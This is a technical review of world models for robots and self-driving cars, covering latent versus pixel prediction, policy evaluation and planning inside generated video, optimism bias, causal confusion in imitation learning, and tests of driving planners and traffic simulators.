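The large gain therefore depended on both subgoals and separate, more abstract states. Adding more levels did not always help. In a block-pushing task, the three-level model did badly, probably because the recordings were so short that it could train on only 58% of the steps available to the single-level version.

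All the models in the comparison predict latent states, so none of this shows that latent states are better than pixels. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), which trains one model both to propose actions and to predict their results, has the same limitation. The model's success rate on tasks with a lot of physical contact was 89.7%, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs.

The higher levels of H-JEPA tend to drop whatever is hard to predict. In the maze, they lost the position of the robot's legs but kept its location, which was useful. In another simulation, they lost track of a second object that moved independently and sometimes jumped to a new place. That object was only a distraction, but the same tendency could make a driving model lose track of a child running into a road, who is also hard to predict.

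Recordings of real robots caused a different problem. The background changed from one recording to the next but stayed the same within each, so it was easy to predict. The model encoded the background and dropped the robot arm, and its planning score was zero. Zhang and colleagues solved this by also training a network to infer the action from two successive states, which forces the states to include what the action changes. However, the planning score on these recordings measures only how closely a planned path follows a skilled human operator's. No robot carried out the plans, so the score doesn't measure what the actions would have achieved.

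*WARP-JEPA* (2026) points out another weakness of H-JEPA, which is that a wrong subgoal at a high level misleads the levels below. It trains a separate network to propose plans and keeps these plans close to demonstrated behaviour, partly to prevent the planner from exploiting errors in the model. This makes the plans safer but discourages the unusual actions for which a causal model would be most useful.

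Predicting latent states doesn't remove confounding either. A JEPA trained on the bottle recordings would receive the same frames and commands as a video generator, so it would also learn that gently gripped bottles rarely slip.

### The dispute over pixels

Supporters of video generation emphasise its potential uses. Runway argues that solving the hardest problems requires models that learn from their mistakes, and that trial and error is much faster in simulation. In *Genie 3*, a talk on Genie 4's predecessor, Ball and Spencer say that users can model counterfactuals by changing the simulated world with text, and that agents could train in an unlimited range of environments. Zhu Jun, founder of the Chinese video company Shengshu, told 科技日报 that once a model can generate the world well, adding interaction and action becomes much easier.

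These are good reasons to want a generated world that responds correctly, but they are weaker evidence that better generation will produce one, because models in the paired tests often made convincing videos in which the outcome did not respond to a change in the cause.

LeCun shares the goal. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, an article on world models, quotes him as saying he cannot imagine a truly intelligent agent that cannot foresee the consequences of its own actions. But he rejects predicting pixels, which he called a false problem in a lecture covered by 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* in September 2026. The H-JEPA paper gives the more specific objection that a state containing every fast-changing detail is a poor guide to progress when the robot only needs to reach a place, in any pose.

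Models can generate video even when some details are unpredictable. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* explains that a model produces a blur if it predicts the average of many possible futures, but can produce a sharp picture if it picks one of them. However, the model must then generate details that may not matter for the decision.

Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is dissatisfied with both methods. In a June interview, *对话智源王仲远* (董, 2026), he distinguishes video generation from world models. He says a world model should predict the next physical state, and that it has to be physically correct, trace effects back to actions, stay consistent over long periods and work in new situations. A video generator can show a herd of flying pigs, and Wang warns that a robot with such a "brain" might think it could run up walls.

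The pigs are not a strong objection, since a generator can draw a fantasy on request and still predict correctly when asked what would really happen. In Wang's other example, which is better, someone fills a bottle next to a clock, and the camera turns away and then back. The clock should show how much time has passed, but Wang says mainstream video generators don't get such things right.

Wang criticizes JEPA, arguing that visual representations do not necessarily evolve according to physical laws. The academy is instead trying to combine language and visual representations in one latent space. Wang showed results from its model Physis-v0.1, including a clock that passed this test, but said the model was at a very early stage.

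A fair comparison would give a pixel model and a latent model the same recordings, actions and planning time, then measure what happens when a robot or simulator carries out their plans. The field has no agreed test of this kind. 科技日报 reports that the academy examined 102 public benchmarks and found them fragmented, with some developers judging tests in which their own models compete.

The best choice also depends on the task. To choose a grip, a planning program needs only a prediction of whether the bottle will slip. But testing a robot policy that takes camera images as input requires a simulator that produces images, either directly or by decoding its latent states.

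## Choosing and testing robot actions inside generated video

Action-conditioned video models take a camera image and a candidate action and generate a video of what happens next. Robot developers use them to score policies without a real robot, to choose actions by comparing generated outcomes, and to train policies. A wrong video can lead a developer to approve a bad policy, a planning program to carry out a bad action, or a policy in training to learn the wrong behavior.

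### Scoring a policy without a real robot

To score a policy in generated video, a program gives the policy a real image of the starting scene. The policy chooses a short movement, the video model generates what the cameras would show next, and the policy chooses its next movement from those images. At the end, a person or an automatic judge decides whether the robot completed the task. The predicted success rate is the fraction of successful episodes over many runs.

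Google DeepMind tested this method in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings so that it could take planned robot positions as input and generate four camera views at once. They scored eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. Some of the 80 combinations of scene and instruction used rephrased, misspelt or Spanish instructions. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged the outcome. Over the whole study, the team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

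The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. This matters little for choosing between policies. If the simulator predicts success rates of 50%, 35% and 20% for policies that really succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, the best one still ranks first. But a developer who needs a success rate of at least 75% would wrongly reject that policy.

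The team also tested unfamiliar conditions. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that soft toys would affect success least, the cloth more and a new object most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.06. To calculate the second measure, each condition is compared with those the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and the largest real difference in success rate is averaged across all conditions. With four conditions, swapping two whose real success rates differ by 12 points would give 0.06. Both figures describe one policy in a few conditions. When the team compared five policies, the predictions worked well for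 backgrounds and soft toys but were less useful for new objects, because all five policies did badly with them.

Some policies also take the robot's joint positions as input. A simulator that assumes the arm always reaches the commanded position will miss cases where something blocks the arm. *ProWorld* (2026) therefore describes a model that predicts the robot's measured state along with the images.

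### Testing for unsafe behaviour

Developers can't safely test whether a robot will hit a person's hand by using a real one, so a Google DeepMind team generated hazardous scenes instead. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to select scenes where the request was ambiguous and the robot had to consider both the picture and the words. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. The robot behaved the same way when the team repeated these scenes with real props.

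Neither case required the video model to predict much physics. The model takes the robot's movements as input, so it only has to draw the scene correctly around them to show that the gripper passes too close to a hand. Predicting whether the scissors would crack the screen is harder, and the team says that contact with small objects remains a problem. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The team gives examples of the hazards it found but doesn't report what share the simulator would miss, so a policy that behaves well in generated video may still be unsafe.

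### How and where policies fail

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares how often and in what ways policies fail. The researchers ran five policies on 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot, then repeated the runs in seven video world models. For each task, they calculated the correlation between the policies' success rates in RoboTwin and in each video model. The average correlation was 0.597 for the best model, DW05, and 0.260 for the next best. It was −0.307 for DreamDojo, so policies that did better in RoboTwin tended to do worse there. When the researchers reran RoboTwin itself, the correlation between the two sets of runs was 0.942, so chance explains little of the video models' lower correlations.

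Even DW05 was almost useless for comparing where policies fail. Its correlation for failures at each stage of a task was 0.052, compared with 0.903 for the rerun. In one task, a policy had to arrange blocks by size. In the conventional simulator, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of episodes and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, it failed while grasping the block in 6% and while placing it in 46%, so a developer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve the wrong skill.

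The researchers also selected 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. The models understated the difference in 95.2% of comparisons. For example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to zero, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Random guesses would also understate most of these differences, because the researchers chose pairs with large ones, but the models often got the direction wrong too.

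Google DeepMind's better results may have several causes. Its model had trained on a large robotics dataset that covered similar tasks, and the team averaged success over five tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task. Google DeepMind's policies may also have differed more in quality, which would make them easier to rank.

### Why planning seeks out errors

For planning, the video model generates a future for each of several candidate actions. A scoring program S rates the results, and the robot carries out the candidate with the highest score,

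m* = argmaxₘ S(Aₘ, Ôₘ | o, g),

where Aₘ is the m-th candidate, Ôₘ its generated future, o the current image and g the goal.

Suppose a robot's log contains 1,000 lifts. The robot gripped 500 eggs gently, and 490 of these lifts (98%) succeeded. It gripped 500 cans firmly, and 499 (99.8%) succeeded. It never gripped an egg firmly, which would break the egg 95% of the time. The eggs are visible to the camera, unlike the contents of the opaque bottles, so the only problem is that the log has no examples of firm grips on eggs.

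At least three rules fit this log equally well:

- Success depends only on the object, so eggs survive 98% of lifts with any grip.
- Success depends only on the grip, so firm grips hold 99.8% of the time on any object.
- Firm grips work on cans and break eggs.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point. Suppose the recorded action is always a fixed function π(x) of the situation x. Then for any predictor f(x, a), the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores the action and fits the recorded outcomes equally well. A real network won't necessarily learn h, but training on the log doesn't penalize it for doing so.

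If the video model has learned the second rule, a firmly gripped egg rises intact in 99.8% of its videos and a gently gripped one in 98%, so the planner chooses the firm grip. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) measures such mistakes by their regret, which is the expected result of the best action minus that of the chosen one, averaged over scenes. In reality, the gentle grip succeeds 98% of the time and the firm grip 5%, so the regret for the egg is 93 percentage points. The paper assumes that the effects of actions can be identified from the recordings, which is not true of the egg log.

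A more accurate model would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that it correctly predicts a broken egg for 95% of firm grips, which differ in angle, speed and finger position, but still predicts 99.8% success for the other 5%. A planner compares one gentle grip with N randomly chosen firm ones. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one firm grip beats the gentle one is

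1 − 0.95ᴺ.

That chance is 5% for one firm grip, 40% for ten and 99.4% for a hundred. The planner always picks the highest score, so the more actions it searches, the more likely it is to pick an action whose score is mistakenly high.

*Search or Scoring?* (2026) calls this bias the optimizer's curse, in which the best of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar warning about planners that sample many actions. In an example from *pico-WAM* (2026), two models each chose from the same 256 plans for pushing a block, and neither chosen plan moved it.

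Scoring a fixed policy carries less of this risk. A policy that learned from the egg log would grip eggs gently, so the video model's errors about firm grips would seldom affect its score. The risk returns when a developer tests many policies and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Does planning with video help?

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether generated futures help simulated robots and other agents complete tasks. One program proposes several plans, a video model generates the outcome of each, and another program picks or revises a plan. The agent then acts, receives a new observation and starts again. The table compares success rates on each task without a video model and with the best video model for that task. In the first three rows, a vision-language model proposes the plans.

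| Task | Without video | With best video model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Handling objects | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Handling objects, plans from a 3D diffusion policy | 24.0% | 44.7% |

The first two tasks mostly require the model to predict how a scene will look from another position. Handling objects depends on contact, and the vision-language model gained only two percentage points there, or four of 200 episodes. That gain is the best of seven results, so the optimizer's curse applies to it too. The 3D diffusion policy gained far more, but it started much lower. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the videos from the benefit of having a second program choose between plans.

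In object recognition, raising the average number of generated futures per episode from 3 to 11 increased one model's success rate from 53.4% to 61.0%, so more search does not always hurt. The candidate actions came from a program that already proposes sensible ones, and choosing an uninformative viewpoint does much less harm than breaking an egg.

Success was more closely related to how accurately a model followed the commanded movements than to how good its videos looked. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that consistent rankings and reliable decisions are more informative than pixel accuracy.

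### Over-optimistic predictions

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines optimism bias as a model's tendency to show success after an action that should fail. In What-If World, for example, the robot arm picked up a marker that it should have missed. Yang and colleagues altered successful robot commands in six ways, such as weakening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist, and checked whether 12 versions of video models still showed success.

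The 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo showed the expected failure in 48.7% of cases. After further training on mostly successful recordings of a humanoid robot, it completed 92% of ordinary tasks, up from 14%, but showed the expected failure in only 23.1% of cases. The 14-billion-parameter version showed it in 12.8% of cases both before and after this training. Wan2.1 had the highest score, 87.2%, but it received the altered action as a written description, which may make the failure easier to show.

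The smaller DreamDojo's score may have fallen partly because of its earlier poor performance, since a model that seldom completes any task will also seldom turn a failure into a success. The test also assumes that the altered commands would fail. When Xu and colleagues ran similar alterations in a simulator, at several levels of severity, 1,196 attempts succeeded and 484 failed. Some of the predictions that MiraBench treats as too optimistic may therefore be correct.

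### Adding failures to the training data

Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports that existing models consistently predict failed attempts less well than successful ones. Xu and colleagues tried to fix this by altering successful demonstrations partway through, carrying out the altered actions and training on the results. In the egg example, this would mean repeating some of the lifts with a firmer grip.

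They first tested the method on Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images, a robot's actions and a value for how well the task will go. They counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. The discrimination score in the table is the probability that a random success gets a higher value than a random failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model without added failures was trained for just as long on the original data.

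| | Failures predicted to succeed | Successes predicted to fail | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, without added failures | 79.6% | 31.0% | 0.495 |
| LIBERO-Goal, with added failures | 30.2% | 38.0% | 0.743 |
| LIBERO-10, without added failures | 2.5% | 99.1% | 0.483 |
| LIBERO-10, with added failures | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.493 |

All the added failures came from LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks. On those tasks, the model's ability to tell success from failure rose from chance to a useful level. On LIBERO-10, it rarely wrongly predicted success, but only because it predicted failure for nearly everything.

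Training on altered demonstrations also worked better than training on a policy's own failures. With 140 failures of each kind, the average gap between the values for successful and failing actions was 0.124 with altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. An altered demonstration changes only the later actions, which separates their effect from that of the scene. However, the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

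Xu and colleagues used a real robot arm to test generated videos of failed attempts to move a cup. Without added failures, 27 of 30 videos ended closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure, compared with 10 of 30 with added failures.

These better predictions did not clearly make robots more successful. Using the improved model to choose the best of several actions had no statistically established benefit, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether it ranks policies better. In another simulator, one version of the training, which included failed attempts, cut a robot's success at opening drawers from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. The same network predicts the video and chooses the robot's actions, so it may have learned to imitate the failures. When the researchers stopped using failed attempts to train its choice of actions, success rose from 17 to 20 of 30 attempts at opening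 drawers and from 23 to all 30 at closing doors.

In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced failures on a larger scale by simulating about 62,000 attempts to grasp 96 objects. They often shifted or rotated the gripper, or closed it at the wrong time. Before further training, none of five existing models predicted the objects' motion much better than a still picture of the first frame. The best model's error was 10.4% lower than the still picture's, and two models did worse than the still picture.

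Zhao and colleagues also compared 100 pairs of attempts that began with the same image but involved different actions. If Iᴬ and Iᴮ are the recorded videos and Îᴬ and Îᴮ the predicted ones, the error is the average over all pixels of

[(Îᴮ − Îᴬ) − (Iᴮ − Iᴬ)]².

Cosmos3 Nano predicted the differences between the actions' effects less accurately than a still picture, which shows no difference. Its error was 7.35 (in thousandths), compared with 6.06 for the still picture. Training on the simulated attempts reduced the error to 4.34. Adding two training objectives, which focused on the areas of contact and tracked points on the objects' surfaces, reduced it to 4.17.

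When half of the training data showed failed grasps with the gripper closed, the model's error in predicting object motion during such failures fell from 12.78 to 10.48 pixels, while training on successful grasps alone gave the best predictions of objects held securely. DreamDojo's overall error in predicting object motion rose from 9.57 to 11.81 pixels after training on the simulated attempts. Zhao and colleagues measured only predictions and left their use in controlling robots to future work.

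### Training a policy with a video model

A policy can train inside a video model and receive a reward when the generated video shows success. This is also a form of search, spread over thousands of attempts. If the model wrongly shows eggs staying intact under a firm grip, training will reward firm grips, and the policy will keep using them on a real robot after training.

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) therefore trains its video model on both successes and failures, using 35,000 pairs of videos and action sequences from 23 simulated tasks. The researchers especially want attempts that nearly succeed, because they force the model to learn small differences in movement and because they resemble the mistakes that policies make.

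A video model can also become part of the policy itself. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes four ways to do this:

- The model generates a video of the future, and a second network works out which actions would produce it.
- The policy uses the model's internal features without waiting for a finished video.
- One network generates the video and the actions together.
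- The policy learns to predict video during training only, as an extra exercise.

The first method has a weakness with eggs, because a video of an egg being lifted without breaking shows where the fingers should go but not how hard they should press. The second network has to work out the force from other information.

*GreenWAM* (2026) examines how such a policy fails. In 19 of 20 failures in familiar scenes, the generated video matched what really happened, including the bad outcome, but the policy chose the wrong action anyway, so better predictions alone would not have helped. In scenes with random changes, 13 of 20 failures came from misperceiving the scene, which led to errors such as grasping the wrong object. Continuing to train the model on video prediction while it learned to act raised success in changed scenes by 8.0% and made no difference in familiar ones.

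The survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) found no benchmark that compares, under the same conditions, policies that predict and plan with policies that act directly. Without one, it is hard to say how much robots gain from predicting the future.

### Do robots need causal models?

Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* that robots and other agents acting in the physical world need models that correctly predict the consequences of their actions. They say current large models are not enough because they mostly learn correlations. The Google DeepMind results seem to contradict this, because a video model with no explicit causal structure ranked policies accurately.

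The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Gupta and colleagues accept that a purely predictive model can be causal if it trains on data from active interventions, even if its developers never use causal theory. Veo's further training on robot recordings may have included some such data. Ranking policies is also easier than planning, since the model only has to respond correctly to the actions those policies take, and errors that affect all the policies equally don't change the ranking.

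But suppose a developer adds a fourth policy, which grips everything firmly, to the three scored earlier, and the tasks involve eggs. This policy actually succeeds 5% of the time, but a model that has learned that firm grips hold would score it at 99.8% and rank it first. The evidence that the rankings are useful therefore covers only policies that behave roughly like those in the training data. Gupta and colleagues' argument is much stronger for choosing among unfamiliar actions. But developers don't necessarily have to build in a causal graph, because recordings of failed actions improved predictions without one.

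### Protections

One protection is to make the planner avoid actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose three models, trained separately on the egg log, predict that a firm grip will succeed 99%, 60% and 6% of the time, while all three predict about 98% for a gentle grip. A planner that uses the lowest prediction for each grip will choose the gentle one. *pico-WAM* cites earlier methods such as PETS, which accounts for uncertainty during the search, and MBPO, which restricts how the planner uses generated futures.

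This works only if the models' predictions differ. If all three have learned that firm grips hold, they will all predict 99.8%. Xu and colleagues also point out that caution is not the same as telling good actions from bad ones. A cautious planner rejects unusual actions that would have worked.

Replanning after every short movement, as in World-in-World, replaces generated images with real ones before errors can build up. This lets the robot correct a gripper that has drifted off course, but it can't undo damage such as a broken egg.

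Trials on real robots are still necessary. Google DeepMind's team recommends combining large-scale testing in simulation with careful small-scale testing on hardware. The real trials should include the policy or plan that scored highest in simulation, because its score is the most likely to be inflated. A small number of trials still cannot rule out rare accidents. A policy that causes harm in 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without causing any.

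A controller that caps the gripper's force will protect an egg even when the video model is wrong. But a cap low enough for eggs may be too low for heavy cans, and if the cap depends on the object, the robot has to recognise the object correctly. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about nursing homes, where robots must touch people and a simple threshold may not keep people safe while still letting the robot do its job. Touch sensors can provide information about contact that cameras miss. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a world model that generates touch signals along with images and trains on real attempts, including missed grasps and early releases.

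## Simulating traffic for autonomous driving

Dangerous situations are rare on real roads, and nobody can safely stage them among ordinary drivers, so developers of self-driving cars rely heavily on simulation. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously on real roads and billions in virtual worlds. Both the driving policy and the simulator can introduce causal errors into these virtual tests. The policy may brake or steer in response to things that accompany danger but don't cause it, and the simulator may show other road users reacting in ways real ones would not. An error in the simulator can also hide an error in the policy.

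### Causal confusion in driving policies

Many driving policies are networks that learn by imitation, predicting what a human driver did from what the car's sensors recorded. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example of how this goes wrong. The camera records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network can predict the recorded braking very well from the light, but on the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, so a policy that relies on the light never starts braking.

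Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames per second and the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The brake light comes on one frame after the braking starts and goes off one frame after it ends. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver's behavior in 598 of the 600 frames. One of its two errors is in the frame where the driver sees a pedestrian and begins to brake. When the policy is in control, it repeats that error in every later frame, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

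The pedestrian stepping out a moment earlier caused both the light and the driver's current braking, so switching the light on from outside would not make the driver brake. Imitation learning estimates P(action | observation), but a policy whose actions change what it observes needs P(action | do(observation)).

Extra information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite as evidence an experiment by Dequan Wang and others, who trained two policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The policies were identical except that one also received a record of the car's recent positions.

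| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Past positions show what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing it. The collision counts varied a lot, but the policy that had looked worse on the recordings did better on all three driving measures.

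Covering the dashboard would fix the first example, but developers don't always know which input to cover, and past positions also contain useful information. Hiding inputs at random during training keeps the network from depending on any one of them. In another method, called DAgger, the policy acts and an expert says what to do in the situations it reaches.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine instead trained a single network to act on any subset of its inputs, then looked for the subset that contained only true causes. Their version of the video game Pong has 30 inputs, which gives about a billion subsets, so they ran the network with a sample of them and used the total rewards to estimate how much each input helped. In two simple control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of runs and did better than hiding inputs at random. Asking an expert also worked in those tasks, but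 not in the video games.

The method needs inputs that separate causes from other information. When the researchers mixed the inputs in one task, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert advice. They did not test the method on realistic driving, where a trial run with the wrong inputs could end in a crash.

Newer policies can take a similar shortcut using the car's own speed, since a car that is moving steadily will usually keep doing so. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that policies can get competitive results using only the car's own motion and navigation instructions. *CausalVAD* (2026) retrains a planner to weaken such links, then tests it with absurd speed readings of zero or 100 metres per second. A planner that compares its speed reading with the camera images should be harder to mislead.

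### Removing road users from recorded scenes

Researchers can test what a trained model responds to by deleting something from a scene and checking whether the output changes. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causal Agents* with models that predict the path of a self-driving car. Five people watched each recorded scene and marked every road user who might influence the car. The researchers counted a road user as causal if at least one person had marked it, yet only 13% qualified on average. They then deleted all the others, which should not have changed the car's path.

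The usual error measure is the average distance between the real path and the closest of six predicted ones. Deleting irrelevant road users raised this error only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres for MultiPath++, because predictions improved in 43% of scenes, which partly cancelled the increases in others. The average size of the change, in either direction, was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across the six model versions tested, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%. The error changed little in most scenes but by more than a metre in a few.

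Some of this sensitivity comes from how drastic the deletion is. An almost empty street may be out of distribution, even if the missing cars were parked far away. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were causal ones, the average change across models was 0.051 metres, compared with 0.145 metres for deleting the causal ones. The models therefore distinguished between the two groups, though imperfectly. In some scenes they seemed to infer the road's position from the other cars instead of the map, and predicted illegal paths when those cars were deleted.

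Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres in one model, and larger training sets also helped. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) describes newer networks that learn which road users affect one another and suppress information about the rest. *ControlledShifts* (2026) uses the same human labels for a harder test. Models are trained on ordinary scenes, then tested on the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, after those road users are deleted.

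*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry instead of expensive human labels to decide which objects should matter. An object scores highly if it is in the car's path or could soon collide with the car. *CADET* then removes each object from the internal representation of SparseDrive, an already trained planner, and measures how far the plan moves. On average, relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones, but in individual frames the most influential irrelevant road user could move the plan as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the usual error measures by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures would not have revealed their influence. The geometric rule can also miss objects that matter, such as a parked van that cannot hit the car but may hide a child.

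Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reversed the test by editing real camera images to remove a pedestrian who should affect the driving plan. They had six published policies plan the next 2.5 seconds from the original and the edited images, then compared both plans with the pedestrian's actual path. The table shows results from Boston and Singapore. The safety gain runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much safer a plan is when the images include a pedestrian the policy would otherwise come too close to.

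| Policy | Planned distance ÷ human's | Safety gain | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

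Replacing the policy's plan with the human driver's path gave a safety gain of 0.57. DiffusionDrive had few collisions largely because it planned to drive only half as far as the human. In a second set of scenes, there were 787 cases in which the plan a policy made without seeing the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the pedestrian. Seeing the pedestrian led to clear avoidance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Darkening the image to look like night shifted every policy's plan more than erasing the pedestrian did.

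These figures probably understate what the policies would do on a road, where they could replan several times a second. The researchers also had to raise the speed reading in many scenes because the real car was standing still. AutoVLA also receives earlier frames, which would not match the new speed.

The results matter especially for Alpamayo, which NVIDIA presents as a reasoning model that explains its driving decisions in words. An explanation such as "slowing for the pedestrian" is believable only if the plan changes when the pedestrian is gone, and in these scenes it hardly did. Yang and colleagues examined only the plans, so their data don't show whether the explanations were wrong too. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, language may improve a policy's driving scores through new shortcuts instead of causal reasoning. In scenes near pedestrians, Alpamayo had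 the best score of the six on NAVSIM, a standard benchmark, which shows that a high score reveals little about why a plan is safe.

### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

Even a policy that reacts to the right things needs a simulator that responds properly to its actions. Suppose a recorded car crosses a junction at 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. In the simulation, the policy brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which the recorded driver did not do.

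The simplest simulator replays the log, so every other road user moves exactly as recorded. The car behind continues at 15 metres per second and hits the braking car after 2.8 seconds. A real driver would have braked, so the collision can't be used to judge the policy. A policy trained in this simulator will learn that stopping at junctions is dangerous.

In rule-based traffic simulations, equations determine how each car drives. A car might, for example, keep enough distance to stop 5 metres short of the vehicle in front if it starts braking one second later and brakes just as hard. Engineers can inspect and change the rules behind each reaction. But simulated cars react only to what the rules cover, and real drivers also hesitate, misjudge gaps and wave each other through.

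Learned traffic models predict the paths of all road users from recordings, which makes their behaviour more varied. However, as in a replayed log, the simulated road users can fail to react to the self-driving car. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the model TrafficBots V1.5. When the model controlled every vehicle, the self-driving car passed through a junction without slowing, although in the recording it had stopped for a yellow light. When the researchers made that car follow the recording, the simulated car behind did not react to the stop and ran into it.

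To measure how common such failures are, they compared the realism of each simulation with and without the self-driving car following its recorded path. They called a model "confused" in a scene if realism fell by more than 0.05.

| Model | Realism | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| TrafficBots V1.5, retrained | 0.655 | 7.2% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

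GUMP's simulations looked more realistic than TrafficBots', but GUMP performed much worse with a car it did not control. Schofield and colleagues think that models that generate all road users' behaviour together during training learn to make the paths fit one another. SMART trains on recorded paths instead. When they retrained TrafficBots, they made randomly selected road users follow their recorded paths, which more than halved the confusion.

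In this test, the self-driving car always does what it did in reality, so a low confusion rate doesn't show that simulated road users would react correctly if it did something else.

### How a simulator can hide a policy's faults

The opposite error is more dangerous. Cars at junctions rarely collide, mostly because drivers avoid turning when it isn't safe. A model that has learned only that collisions are rare will show safe outcomes even for a policy that turns at the wrong moment.

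Suppose we have 1,000 recordings of a car waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming one. In 200 of them, the oncoming driver signals that they will give way with a gesture that the camera misses. The waiting driver turns in 190 of these 200 recordings and in 10 of the other 800. Turning in front of a driver who has not given way causes a collision half the time.

| Oncoming driver | Recorded turns | Collisions |
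|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 190 | 0 |
| Does not give way | 10 | 5 |

The oncoming driver gave way in 95% of the recorded turns, and 2.5% of the turns ended in a collision. If a policy always turned at once, only 20% of real oncoming drivers would give way, and 40% of the turns would end in a collision. But a video model that learned perfectly from the recordings would still show collisions in 2.5% of that policy's turns.

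In most of the generated videos, the oncoming car slows down, but for the wrong reason. In the training data, a turn was a sign that the other driver had already given way, and the model reproduces that association even when the policy turns without looking. The simulator therefore seems reactive. The braking log had the same confounding, but here it makes a reckless action look safe.

If the oncoming car had visibly begun to slow, the model could tell the two situations apart, but it would still have only ten examples of a driver turning in front of a car that kept going. A simulator therefore needs data on bad driving as well as good driving, or rules for what happens when someone drives badly.

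### What developers say about their driving world models

Driving world models generate what the car's sensors would record, so developers can test a whole policy, including its perception. Waymo built its World Model by adapting Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to produce lidar data (laser measurements of distance) as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's actions, the layout of the scene and, through text, conditions such as weather. Waymo's simulated scenes include a tornado and an elephant on the road.

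Waymo also advertises "what if" simulations of past drives, for instance to find out whether its car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The answer depends on what the other driver would have done. Waymo says its model stays realistic on a new route, where methods that reconstruct a scene from recorded images break down because they lack the necessary views. This claim is about appearance, and the announcement includes no measurements of how other road users react. Engineers can also set the behaviour of other road users themselves, which is useful for testing, but the reaction is then an assumption rather than a prediction.

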